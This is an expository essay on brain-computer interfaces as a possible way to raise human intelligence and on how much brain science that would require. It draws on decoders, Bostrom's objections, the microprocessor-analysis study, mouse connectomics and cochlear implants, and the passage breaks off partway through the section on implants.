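# Brain-computer interfaces as a route to higher human intelligence, and how much of the brain must be understood first

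## What a brain-computer interface is, and what it could mean to understand the brain

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that passes signals directly between the brain and a computer, without using muscles or sense organs. Some BCIs record the brain's activity and turn it into commands, such as moving a cursor on a screen. Others send signals into the brain, for instance as small electric currents, and some do both. Researchers have built most BCIs for people with paralysis or another serious neurological condition. Since the 1960s, however, some engineers and writers have hoped that a close link with computers could also make healthy people more capable. Some of them have thought this could happen well before anyone explains how the brain works.

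Definitions of "brain-computer interface" (BCI) differ, mostly over purpose. *The Evolution of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of clinical uses, restricts the term to devices that decode a person's intent to give people with severe motor impairments another way to communicate. This excludes devices that only stimulate the brain and devices built for healthy users. The computer scientist Jacques Vidal, who introduced the term in the 1970s, used it much more broadly. According to *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope*, he applied it to any computer-based system that produced detailed information about brain function. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* takes a middle position and divides BCIs into those that read from the brain, those that write to it, and an emerging class that does both. This usage best suits the question of higher ability,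 since a device might raise ability by either reading or writing.

### Signals and where to get them

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, the voltage jumps and falls back within about a thousandth of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the neuron's output fibre (the axon) and influences the cells at the far end. A neuron's spikes all look similar, so their timing and frequency carry most of the information. An electrode must be within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a cell to pick up its spikes clearly.

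Field potentials are slower changes in voltage, produced mostly by currents flowing in and out of many thousands of neurons as they receive input. These currents largely cancel unless the neurons act in step, in which case they add up and reach a distant electrode. The fastest part of the field potential, known as high gamma, tends to rise when the neurons near an electrode fire more, so it is a rough substitute for counting spikes.

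*Brain-Computer Interfaces For Communication and Control* lists three places where electrodes can detect the brain's electrical signals: on the scalp, on the surface of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and within the brain. Electrodes can also detect these signals from inside a blood vessel.

| Where the electrodes sit | What they pick up | What it takes to put them there |
|---|---|---|
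| On the scalp (electroencephalography, EEG) | Field potentials, blurred over centimetres of cortex | A cap or headband |
| Inside a blood vessel beside the cortex | Field potentials from the cortex next to the vessel | A catheter, with no opening in the skull; some risk of clots, and few possible sites |
| On the brain's surface (electrocorticography, ECoG) | Field potentials from a few millimetres of cortex, including high gamma | Surgery to open the skull; the grid does not pierce the cortex |
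| Inside the tissue | Spikes from single neurons, and nearby field potentials | Surgery, and electrodes that pierce the cortex |

The skull accounts for much of this trade-off. According to *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, scalp recording avoids surgery but has to work through bone and skin, while a surgical implant may improve the signal. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, list the risks of that surgery as scarring, haemorrhage, infection and brain damage. Adding scalp electrodes helps only up to a certain density, beyond which neighbouring electrodes pick up nearly the same blurred signal. Implants have a different limitation, because an array a few millimetres across misses nearly all activity elsewhere in the brain, and even the largest current implants sample a tiny fraction of its roughly 86 billion neurons.

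Stimulation is usually less precise than recording, even through the same electrode. The current changes the voltage across nearby cell membranes and makes neurons fire. It also excites axons that pass near the electrode, so cells some distance away fire too. Many of these cells fire at the same instant, which neurons seldom do on their own. Magnetic pulses, weak currents through the scalp and focused ultrasound can change brain activity without surgery, but they act on volumes far larger than a single cell.

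### One complete loop

A woman with a paralysed arm might have a small array of electrodes in her motor cortex, the strip of the brain that sends out commands for movement. To move a cursor to the right, she tries to move her hand that way. Neurons in the hand area receive input from elsewhere in the brain, and one of them crosses its threshold and fires. The electrode beside it picks up a dip in voltage of perhaps 100 microvolts. An amplifier enlarges the signal, a converter samples it thousands of times a second, and a filter removes the slow fluctuations. Each time the remaining voltage dips past a set level, the computer counts a spike. Every few hundredths of a second, it sends the counts from all the electrodes to the decoder, a program that infers the intended movement from the recorded activity.

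A simple decoder is a weighted sum:

sideways speed = w₁(r₁ − b₁) + w₂(r₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(rₙ − bₙ)

Here r is the current firing rate on a channel, b is its usual rate, and w is a weight that sets how much the channel counts and in which direction. To find the weights, researchers ask the user to watch a cursor move to a series of targets while trying to follow it. The computer then calculates the weights that best reproduce those movements from the recorded rates, so researchers don't have to know why a particular neuron fires more for movements to the right.

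One neuron is not enough to identify a movement reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron fires 40 times a second for a movement to the right and 20 times a second for one to the left. In 50 milliseconds, it fires on average twice for right and once for left, but the counts vary at random, so a single count is weak evidence of the direction. With 100 such neurons, the average totals are about 200 spikes for right and 100 for left. If the neurons vary independently and the variance of each count equals its mean (a common first approximation), the standard deviations of these totals are only about 14 and 10, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Real neurons share some of their noise, so adding neurons helps less than this calculation suggests.

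When the cursor moves, light from the screen reaches the woman's eyes, and her visual cortex responds about a tenth of a second later. She sees the cursor drifting too high and adjusts her attempt, so her neurons fire differently and the next set of counts changes the cursor's course. *Poststroke Cognitive Impairment Research Progress on Application of Brain-Computer Interface* lists the same parts as signal acquisition, feature extraction, classification, external control and, finally, user feedback. Without that feedback, the user could not correct the decoder's mistakes, and her brain would have nothing to learn from.

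Given feedback, the brain can do all of the learning needed to control a BCI. Between 1969 and 1971, the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz and his collaborators connected single neurons in the cortex of monkeys to the needle of a meter. The monkeys learned to move the needle for food, without a computer fitting a decoder to their neural activity. *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope* credits Fetz and his collaborators with the first BCI based on neurons. In a modern system, both the program and the user may adapt, sometimes at the same time, and it can be hard to tell which caused an improvement.

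### Restoration and augmentation

Restoration returns a lost or damaged ability towards the normal level, while augmentation raises a healthy person's ability above what it is without the device. An implant that let a paralysed person communicate ten times faster would still count only as restoration if she remained slower than people who can talk.

Erler and Müller define enhancement somewhat differently. They say a technology enhances a person if it improves some function beyond the normal or gives a capability that unenhanced people lack, so a treatment can also be an enhancement. Their example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which protect health by giving people an immunity they do not normally have. By the same reasoning, a paralysed patient who controls a computer by thought has arguably gained a "supernormal" capacity. That capacity has little bearing on intelligence, though, because healthy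 people already move cursors well by hand. The fair comparison is how quickly and accurately people can move a cursor by thought and by hand.

Augmentation can mean quicker access to a computer or better thinking by the person. Schalk (2008) is concerned with access. In *Brain–computer symbiosis*, he argues that the interface between people and computers has become "a serious impediment" to getting the full benefit of computers, and that direct communication with the brain might remove this obstacle. Someone with such a link could issue a command or look up a fact sooner. Better thinking would mean that the person remembers more, learns faster or reasons more accurately while still doing the mental work themselves. Erler and Müller make a similar distinction using a pocket calculator, which gives its owner the right answer by doing the arithmetic for her, without changing her mathematical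 ability. They use "intellectual augmentation" for the whole range of such improvements and reserve "enhancement" for those that change the person's own functioning.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to give the person a problem that the computer can't help with. A stimulator that improved memory would make a difference, but a faster link to a search engine would not. Some products are still hard to classify. BrainCo makes an EEG headband, which some Chinese schools have tried, and claims that its data can be used to design games that train sustained attention. If the training worked, the child's own attention would improve and stay improved without the headband, but Erler and Müller note that the claim is disputed.

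Quicker access might also change how people think. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart looked for ways to make people better at complex problems in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He argued that the tools people use to handle symbols shape their thinking. In one experiment he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, clumsier and more tiring. He reasoned that if people had never had a better tool, they would probably have kept records very differently and their society would have developed differently. Individuals would also have been held back by the effort of calculating and of writing out long, careful arguments. But the experiment only showed that the brick slowed down handwriting, and the wider effects are conjecture. Even if Engelbart was right, thought would not necessarily keep improving as tools became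 faster than a keyboard.

### Four grades of understanding

People who disagree about whether a device requires an understanding of the brain often mean different things by "understanding." We can separate four grades of understanding and illustrate each with the cursor.

The least demanding kind of understanding is knowing where in the brain a function sits. A surgeon who knows which part of the motor cortex serves the hand can put the electrodes in a sensible place, but cannot tell from that alone what any of the signals mean.

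An input-output model is fitted to data to predict one set of signals from another, without describing how the circuit between them works. The weighted sum above is one example. Researchers can also fit such a model for stimulation, by recording which sensation a person reports for each pattern of current. These models are reliable only in conditions close to those in which they were fitted, and they can mislead researchers about causes. For example, a neuron may fire whenever the hand moves to the right without helping to produce the movement. A decoder could use that neuron's activity to predict the movement, but stimulating the neuron would not help move the hand.

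Knowing the circuit mechanism means knowing which cells excite or inhibit which others, and how their interaction produces the result. Someone who knew this could predict the effect of an untried intervention, such as silencing one type of cell. Neuroscientists have explanations like this for some small circuits, including parts of the retina.

A full model of the brain, which no one has, would explain and reproduce how the brain thinks. For example, it would cover a person's decision to move a cursor as well as the movement.

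The grades need not be reached in order. A program can find a useful mapping in EEG from the whole head before anyone knows which area produced the signal, and the same device may rely on a known mechanism in one part of the brain and on little more than a known location in another. Engelbart describes a working computer at successive levels, from statements in a programming language through machine commands, hardware units, logic circuits and transistors to the physics of particles, where human understanding ends. A programmer can do excellent work at the top level without knowing anything about transistors. But engineers designed computers to allow this, and the brain, which nobody designed, may not have levels that can be understood so independently.

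### The early history of the idea

*Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a medical review, traces recordings of the brain's electrical activity to Richard Caton, who made them in animals in 1875, and Hans Berger, who made the first human EEG in 1924. The hope of greater intellectual power arose later and separately, among people who worked with computers and were not considering electrodes.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" through shared drawing surfaces, wall displays and speech. His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. The log covered only one person, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate, but it suggests a gain that requires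 no access to the brain. He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would first do militarily significant thinking in about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

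Licklider also reported that people working on speech recognition had assumed it must wait for knowledge about acoustics, phonetics and psychology to accumulate gradually. By 1960 many of them expected computers to help them gather that knowledge faster, and quite a few suspected that a sophisticated program could recognise speech without much of it, using an input-output model.

Engelbart took a similar view of the mind. He proposed to make the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods more intelligent, rather than to raise anyone's native intelligence. He thought this work "need not wait upon the understanding of the mental processes" involved, and he planned to experiment and use any theory that helped. But his tools stayed outside the skull and reached the mind through the eyes and hands, which evolution and schooling had already prepared for this use.

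*Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication* (Vidal, 1973) gave the field its name. Leuthardt, Roland and Ray quote Vidal's question of whether brain signals observable in an EEG could carry information to a computer or control "prosthetic devices or spaceships". His own, more modest system recorded the response of the visual cortex through the scalp and used it to determine where the user was looking. It might not count as a brain-computer interface under a strict reading of the modern definition, because people aim their eyes with muscles.

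The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge then connected such interfaces with superhuman intelligence. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and named four ways it might come about: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the use of networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI. He argued that the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans, so building on human intelligence ought to be easier than working out what we are and then making a machine that reproduces all of that. Elon Musk's later case for merging with AI also relies on intimate interfaces between people and computers.

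Vinge thought some brain links would require more knowledge of neuroscience than others. At a low bit rate, he wrote, human learning is so flexible that designers might not have to select the target neurons precisely, and even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. A fast connection that added to the brain's existing pathways would be far harder, and he thought pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested experiments on animal embryos, so that the brain could form around the grid.

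## The argument that a brain need not be understood to be improved

Licklider's speech engineers, Engelbart and Vinge all hoped to get results before the theory was ready. Applied to implants, that hope becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Access: engineers can read useful signals from a brain, or write useful signals into it, without a full model of the brain.
2. Learning: a computer, or the brain itself, can learn the mapping between those signals and something outside the brain.
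3. Benefit: a mapping learned in this way can carry something that improves the person's thinking.

If all three premises hold, a BCI could raise someone's intelligence before anyone can explain how the brain thinks. But the access and learning premises could hold while the benefit premise fails. The cursor decoder meets the first two, yet a healthy person who used one would reason no better than before. Access and learning provide a working channel, but there may be nothing worth sending through it, or the brain may be unable to use what it receives. The benefit premise therefore needs separate evidence, which success with cursors or robot arms does not provide.

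### The engineers' version

In *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an April 2017 essay on his blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban reported his conversations with the founding team of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. He listed our poor understanding of the brain among the challenges that look large but probably won't be the main obstacle, drawing on Philip Sabes, a neuroscientist on the team. Sabes conceded that engineers would have trouble if they had to understand the brain before they could interact with it substantively, but he thought they could decode what they needed "without truly understanding the dynamics of the computation in the brain". He said that reading information out was an engineering problem, and that explaining where it came from and how the neurons were organised was a separate, scientific one. Urban added that once neurons could communicate with computers,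 machine learning could do much of the remaining work.

Sabes was talking about decoding. His remarks support the access premise, and they support the learning premise when a machine does the learning, but he did not claim that a decoder would make anyone think better. He also did not dismiss theory. He expected engineering to advance the science, much as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, taught the best human players new strategies. The new science would then help the engineers.

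Urban also had doubts. He wrote that researchers working with about 100 neurons learn which firings go with which simple commands, and that this would not work with millions of signals. He compared the method to translating by swapping words between two dictionaries, and thought computers would need a big leap in machine learning to understand "the language of the brain". Translation programs have since become fluent by training on enormous collections of text, without being given a theory of language, which supports Sabes's view. But people had already written that text, often with the same meaning in two languages, and nobody has a comparable archive of neural activity labelled with the matching thoughts.

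Ari Benjamin, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, took the opposite view to Sabes in comments to BBC News, which appear in Penn Today's *Elon Musk to show off working brain-hacking device*. He predicted that Neuralink would someday run into our lack of basic understanding "no matter how many neurons they record from". He said goals and movement plans are hard to decode without understanding the neural code. The cursor decoder is a counterexample for simple movements, but his argument is stronger for goals. A person may hold a goal for years without making any particular movement, so researchers can't easily collect examples in which they know both the neural activity and the goal.

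### What a machine needs in order to learn

A decoder learns by comparing its output with a right answer. For the cursor, the computer picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

error = Σₜ (vₜ − v̂ₜ)²

Here vₜ is the speed of the training cursor at moment t, and v̂ₜ is the speed the decoder calculates from the neurons' firing. Researchers know vₜ because they programmed the cursor's movements. For speech, they can ask a volunteer to attempt a sentence shown on the screen.

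Andrew Schwartz, a neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that anyone can do the same for higher mental functions. A decoding algorithm has to relate neural activity to a defined quantity, and he has asked what cognition is and how one would write an equation for it. Nobody knows what to put in place of v in the formula above.

One answer to Schwartz is to pick something narrower than cognition that researchers can define, such as whether a person later remembers a word or missed a signal, and train a program to predict it. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes an implant that improved rats' performance on a simple memory task. The rats only had to remember either the left lever or the right lever, so a microprocessor could learn to tell the two firing patterns apart. Bostrom questions how well the method would work with more memories, because the number of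 possible mappings grows explosively with the number of neurons. Schwartz's objection leaves room for devices that help with one well-defined task, but it is much more serious for a device meant to improve reasoning in general.

A similar difficulty arises in the other direction, when a computer sends signals into the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) argues that programmers don't know how to write code that transforms signals in ways useful to a neural mind. He calls this the fundamental problem with using BCIs to make people better at creative, philosophical problem-solving. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons may already be able to organise themselves around new connections.

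Perhaps nobody needs to write that code. A program could try different patterns of stimulation, give the person a reasoning test after each one, and keep the patterns that raise the score. This requires no theory of the brain, but it requires a great many trials. If each of 100 electrodes is either on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns, and a person who lives to 80 has only about 2.5 billion seconds.

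A good search program would not have to try every pattern, because similar patterns may have similar effects, but measuring those effects would still be slow. Suppose that scores on a ten-minute test vary between sittings with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that one pattern raises the true score by 1 point. After n sittings with the pattern and n without it, the standard error of the difference is 5√(2/n). Reducing that to half a point takes n = 200, which means 400 sittings, or about 67 hours of testing for a single pattern. Practice would probably also raise the scores during that time. The cursor decoder, by contrast, gets a new error to learn from every few hundredths of a second.

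A researcher who knew how the circuit worked could rule out most of the patterns in advance. Without that knowledge, the search is still possible, but it could easily take longer than one person's lifetime.

### Formats, bottlenecks and adaptation

Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks BCIs are unlikely to produce superintelligence, by which he means intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields. A device could fall far short of that and still improve someone's thinking, but most of his reasons would also apply to smaller gains.

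Bostrom begins by noting that computers can exchange files because their programs use standard formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing higher-level content. Which neurons help represent a concept depends on the person's experiences, genes and chance, so a simple mapping from one brain's neurons to another's would not transfer a thought. People use language instead. The speaker encodes a thought in shared symbols, and the listener decodes it. An implant could in principle do this encoding and decoding, but it would have to match firing patterns in one brain to patterns with the same meaning in the other, in real time. Bostrom thinks this is probably as hard as building human-level AI. He adds that the detailed understanding needed for such an interface would seem to lead directly to an AI modelled on the brain.

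In that last step, Bostrom assumes that only people who understood neural computation in detail could build the translator. This contradicts the learning premise, since a neural network might learn the translation without anyone understanding it. But the network would need many pairs of patterns that mean the same thing, and those are hard to get. Researchers could show two people the same films and match their responses, but the resulting mapping would cover what the two people saw and might not work for a private chain of reasoning.

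The problem of formats is also smaller near the senses and the muscles. Surgeons can find the hand area in almost anyone's motor cortex, though researchers must fit the decoder again for each user. Adjusting for individual differences takes a training session when the user is controlling a cursor, but it could take far more work for abstract ideas.

Bostrom also argues that human intelligence is limited by how quickly the brain can make sense of data, and that the eyes already bring in plenty. If taking in information accounts for a fraction p of the time someone spends on a problem, an instantaneous link can speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). For someone who spends a fifth of the time taking things in and the rest working out what they mean, the limit is 1.25. Bostrom says that going further would require upgrading the neural machinery that interprets the data. That includes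 almost all of the brain, so the result would be a "whole brain prosthesis", or artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be inside a skull.

Bostrom's argument works well against devices that deliver more raw data, but less well against a device that improves one stage of thinking. If a person's performance on some task depends mainly on how reliably she stores new memories, better storage would help her even if the rest of her brain stayed the same. Nobody has shown that reasoning in general has a single weak stage like this, though Bostrom has not ruled it out.

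Some stimulators carry no information for the brain to interpret, so the points about formats and processing speed hardly apply to them. Bostrom's own example is the implant for Parkinson's disease, which supplies current to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. He describes a video of a man slumped immobile in a chair. When the current is switched on, the man gets up, walks across the room and does a pirouette. This is good evidence for the access premise. But Bostrom also cites a study in which patients with these implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. Whether the current or the surgery was responsible, a device can do its intended job well and still affect thinking in unwanted ways.

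The remaining hope, according to Bostrom, is that the brain would adapt to the implant. If it were permanently connected to an outside resource, it might gradually learn what the incoming signals meant and which of its own states the device responded to, much as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes and ears. The implant would not have to be intelligent, and nobody would have to work out the brain's code. Bostrom doubts that much would be gained. If the brain can learn to find patterns in an arbitrary stream of signals to the cortex, he argues, the same information could be sent to the retina as an image or to the ear as sound. The brain could use the same plasticity, and the person would avoid surgery.

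This reply is persuasive for information that comes from a computer, but weaker for closed-loop stimulation, which could respond to a lapse in attention by changing the activity of the circuit involved. A picture on a screen can't do that directly, although a well-timed beep might restore attention just as effectively. The optimists' comparison with infants also has a weakness. An infant's eyes send signals along pathways that evolved to carry them, at an age when the brain is unusually plastic. An adult with electrodes in an arbitrary patch of cortex has neither advantage, so only experiments can show how much an adult brain would learn.

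### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

If engineers do need to understand the brain, it matters how close neuroscientists are to a full model. Many neuroscientists think they mainly lack data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this belief on a machine that people already understand completely.

They took their inspiration from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells the joke in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer traces the radio's components and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each and observes what happens, perhaps finding a peculiar, statistically significant buzz.

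Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, connect. A simulation built from this map could run the original games and show the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. No one has data nearly this complete from a brain. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as three kinds of behaviour and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

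The researchers knew what a satisfying explanation of the processor would look like, because computer science students learn one. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then moves numbers between small stores called registers, or combines them in an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

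| Method | What it found in the chip | Why the finding misleads or falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that all three games needed to start, and 186 that only one game needed | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
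| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The tuned transistors that they examined had no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that looked much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the method missed the influence of the accumulator on the registers |
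| Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | The patterns gave little idea of how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data would not be enough for a real understanding of the brain. They cautioned, however, that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, including its far greater parallelism and its evolutionary origin. They also noted that their simulation covered only the first few seconds of each game, which left much of what the chip can do unused, and that newer methods might work better than the classic ones they used. They thought the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if a better theory had led them to look for adders. Still, the chip was in many respects easier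 to study than a brain. It has far fewer parts, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could manipulate any part of it.

The experiment supports Sabes's claim about reading. The six patterns captured the clock and the read-write signal, so a decoder could have extracted both without anyone understanding the chip's design. Improving the chip would take more understanding. Switching on a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would not make *Donkey Kong* run better, and driving a transistor tuned to brightness would not necessarily brighten the screen. An engineer could speed up the chip by giving it a faster adder, but only if she knew that it had an adder and what the adder did.

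The experiment also shows that someone can reproduce a system without explaining it. The simulation ran the games correctly before Jonas and Kording analysed it, because its builders knew all the connections and exactly how each transistor turns inputs into outputs. To simulate a brain in the same way, neuroscientists would need a complete wiring diagram and a description of how each neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) behaves. They have begun to get the wiring diagrams.

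### What the new wiring maps have changed

In 1979, the biologist Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called MICrONS that came much closer to this than Crick had thought possible. The team first recorded about 76,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched films. The neurons carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when they are active. The team then cut the same piece of tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed most of them with electron microscopes over six months. Software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from these images, but people have checked and corrected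 its work for only a subset of the neurons.

Data on activity and wiring from the same tissue let neuroscientists test ideas about how a circuit works, such as whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. In a companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers found that they do, across layers and across visual areas, though this explains only a small part of the circuit's mechanism.

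The project has also produced better input-output models. The network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* learned from neurons' responses to natural videos and could then predict their responses to other kinds of images. This weakens the rule that such models work only in conditions close to those they were fitted in. The researchers have started to relate the model's description of each neuron to the neuron's anatomy.

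The most advanced wiring diagram of a whole brain is the fruit fly's. According to Bae and colleagues, technology developed for MICrONS helped to reconstruct it, and it was the first for an adult animal since that of the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

Mapping a human brain is much further off. The images of roughly one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took up 2 petabytes. A human brain occupies more than a million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same resolution would take more than 2 zettabytes. The method also destroys the tissue, so a surgeon could never use it to map a patient's brain before putting in an implant. A map of someone else's brain could show which types of cell usually connect, which might help in choosing where to stimulate. But Bostrom's translator would need information about which of the patient's own neurons represent a particular idea, and another person's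 map could not provide that.

Even a good map of a brain does not by itself show how the brain works. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and activity of a much simpler system, and their methods still did not reveal how it worked. MICrONS has brought neuroscientists closer to knowing the mechanisms of some circuits in the mouse's visual cortex, but a full model of a human brain is still a long way off. Anyone who hopes to raise intelligence with an implant in the near future therefore has to rely on the argument that such a model isn't necessary.

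### Three questions for every device

The argument is too general to settle in the abstract, but each premise suggests a question about real devices:

1. What did the designers understand? The lower the grade of understanding they needed, the better the device supports the access premise.
2. What did the learning: the machine, the brain or both? If the machine did it, the designers needed a defined target and enough examples. If the brain did it, the user needed feedback and time, and the result may depend on her age or on which part of the brain received the signals.
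3. How does the result compare with a healthy person who has no implant? The answer separates restoration from augmentation.

The Parkinson's stimulator that Bostrom describes improves a patient's movement, although its designers had no full model of the brain. They knew where to send the current and something about the circuit there. Neither a computer nor the patient has to learn a code. The man in the video moves far better than he did a minute earlier, but no better than a healthy person his age.

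## Hearing, sight and touch implants

An implant that replaces a sense has to deliver information the user's brain can interpret, whereas the Parkinson's stimulator only has to deliver current. The cochlear implant has the longest clinical record of these implants. Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp report in *Rethinking Cochlear Implants* (2026) that more than a million people have received one, and that many of them can talk on the telephone or attend mainstream schools. It is a borderline BCI, since it stimulates the nerve from the ear rather than the brain, but it is the best available test of whether people can learn to use a crude artificial code.

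### From sound to pulses

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue that runs along the coiled inner ear (the cochlea). The end nearest the eardrum responds most to high frequencies and the far end to low ones. About 3,500 inner hair cells along the membrane turn the vibration into signals in the auditory nerve, so the position of an active nerve fibre carries information about frequency. The timing of the signals is also informative, because the fibres tend to fire in step with the sound wave. Loss of hair cells is the most common cause of severe deafness, and it often leaves enough nerve fibres for an implant to stimulate.

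A surgeon threads 12 to 24 electrodes into the cochlea, so that each lies near fibres for a different range of frequencies. *Bilateral Cochlear Implant Processing of Coding Strategies With CCi-MOBILE* describes the processing, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A microphone picks up the sound, and a processor behind the ear filters it into frequency bands, one for each electrode.
2. In each band, the processor keeps the envelope (the slow rise and fall in strength) and discards the fast wave inside it.
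3. The processor compresses the envelope to fit the range of currents that the user can tolerate.
4. A transmitter sends the result through the skin to the implant.
5. The electrodes emit brief pulses in turn, usually 900 to 1,500 a second on each electrode. The envelope sets the strength of the pulses but has no effect on their timing.

The third step follows a rule of this form:

current = T + (C − T) × g(E)

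Here E is the envelope, T is the weakest current the user can hear on that electrode, C is the strongest current she finds comfortable, and g is a logarithmic function that runs from 0 to 1. An audiologist finds T and C by asking the user, so nobody needs to measure how her nerve responds.

The electrodes fire one at a time because current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, and simultaneous pulses would interfere. Some processors also skip the weaker bands in each cycle. According to *En route to sound coding strategies for optical cochlear implants*, several studies found that this gave better results than stimulating all the bands.

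### What users can hear

Most people with hearing implants learn to recognise speech, though it usually takes many months of practice. Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp collect figures that show how little information the implants give them.

| Measure | Implant users | Normal hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequency channels | Often about 8; perhaps 12 to 16 with newer arrays | About 40 by position alone |
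| Range from faintest to loudest usable signal | 8 to 20 decibels | 120 decibels |
| Distinguishable steps of loudness | About 5 to 45 | 83 |
| Smallest detectable difference in arrival time between the ears | About 270 microseconds on average, for people deafened as adults | About 25 to 70 microseconds |

Speech remains intelligible because the envelopes of a few frequency bands are often enough to identify words. *The 100 Most-Cited Manuscripts in Hearing Implants* recounts that Blake Wilson, who led the development of the standard pulse method, later pointed out that the brain can also make sense of unnatural-sounding input and gets better at it over time. But how the implant codes sound matters too. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and his colleagues chose people who already did well with an older processor, which sent continuous waveforms to all the electrodes at once. Their speech scores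 rose greatly when they switched to pulses delivered to the electrodes in turn.

Background noise remains a problem for cochlear implant users because it corrupts the sound envelopes that the implant transmits, and the small number of channels leaves little else to separate one voice from another. *An Evaluation of the Temporal Integrator Processing Strategy for Cochlear Implants* cites studies in which speech perception improved little beyond four to eight independent channels, although newer work with some devices has found further gains.

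Music is harder still. People with normal hearing can detect a change in pitch of less than a tenth of a semitone, which is far too fine for eight channels. The fixed pulse rate also removes most of the timing information. At 900 pulses a second, a deep voice at 80 hertz gets about eleven pulses per cycle, enough to trace the wave's rise and fall, but the A above middle C, at 440 hertz, gets only two. Sending pulses faster would help only up to a point, because nerve fibres start to fall out of time with electrical pulses at about 300 to 500 a second. Speakers of Chinese and other tonal languages have this trouble with pitch in ordinary conversation, because a change of pitch can change the meaning of a word.

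### How far learning can replace a correct code

Practice cannot recover information that the processor has discarded. It is less clear whether the brain could use that information if engineers restored it. Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp study this question using sound direction. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Two ordinary implants scramble this timing difference because each runs on its own clock. Even when researchers bypass the usual processors and deliver precisely timed pulses, most users judge the difference poorly. In one study of ten children who became deaf before they learned to speak, seven had no measurable sensitivity to differences of up to 1,600 microseconds.

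The usual explanation is a critical period, an early stage of life in which a circuit needs input to develop normally. To test it, Rosskothen‐Kuhl, Schnupp and their colleagues deafened newborn rats, gave them implants in both ears in young adulthood, and trained them to lick a spout on the side that received the earlier pulse. On average, the 16 rats could detect timing differences of 35 microseconds, about as well as rats with normal hearing. The team also recorded from the auditory midbrain of deafened rats within hours of implantation, before they had any chance to learn from an implant. About 85 per cent of the sites responded to small timing differences, compared with 83 per cent in rats that had grown up hearing.

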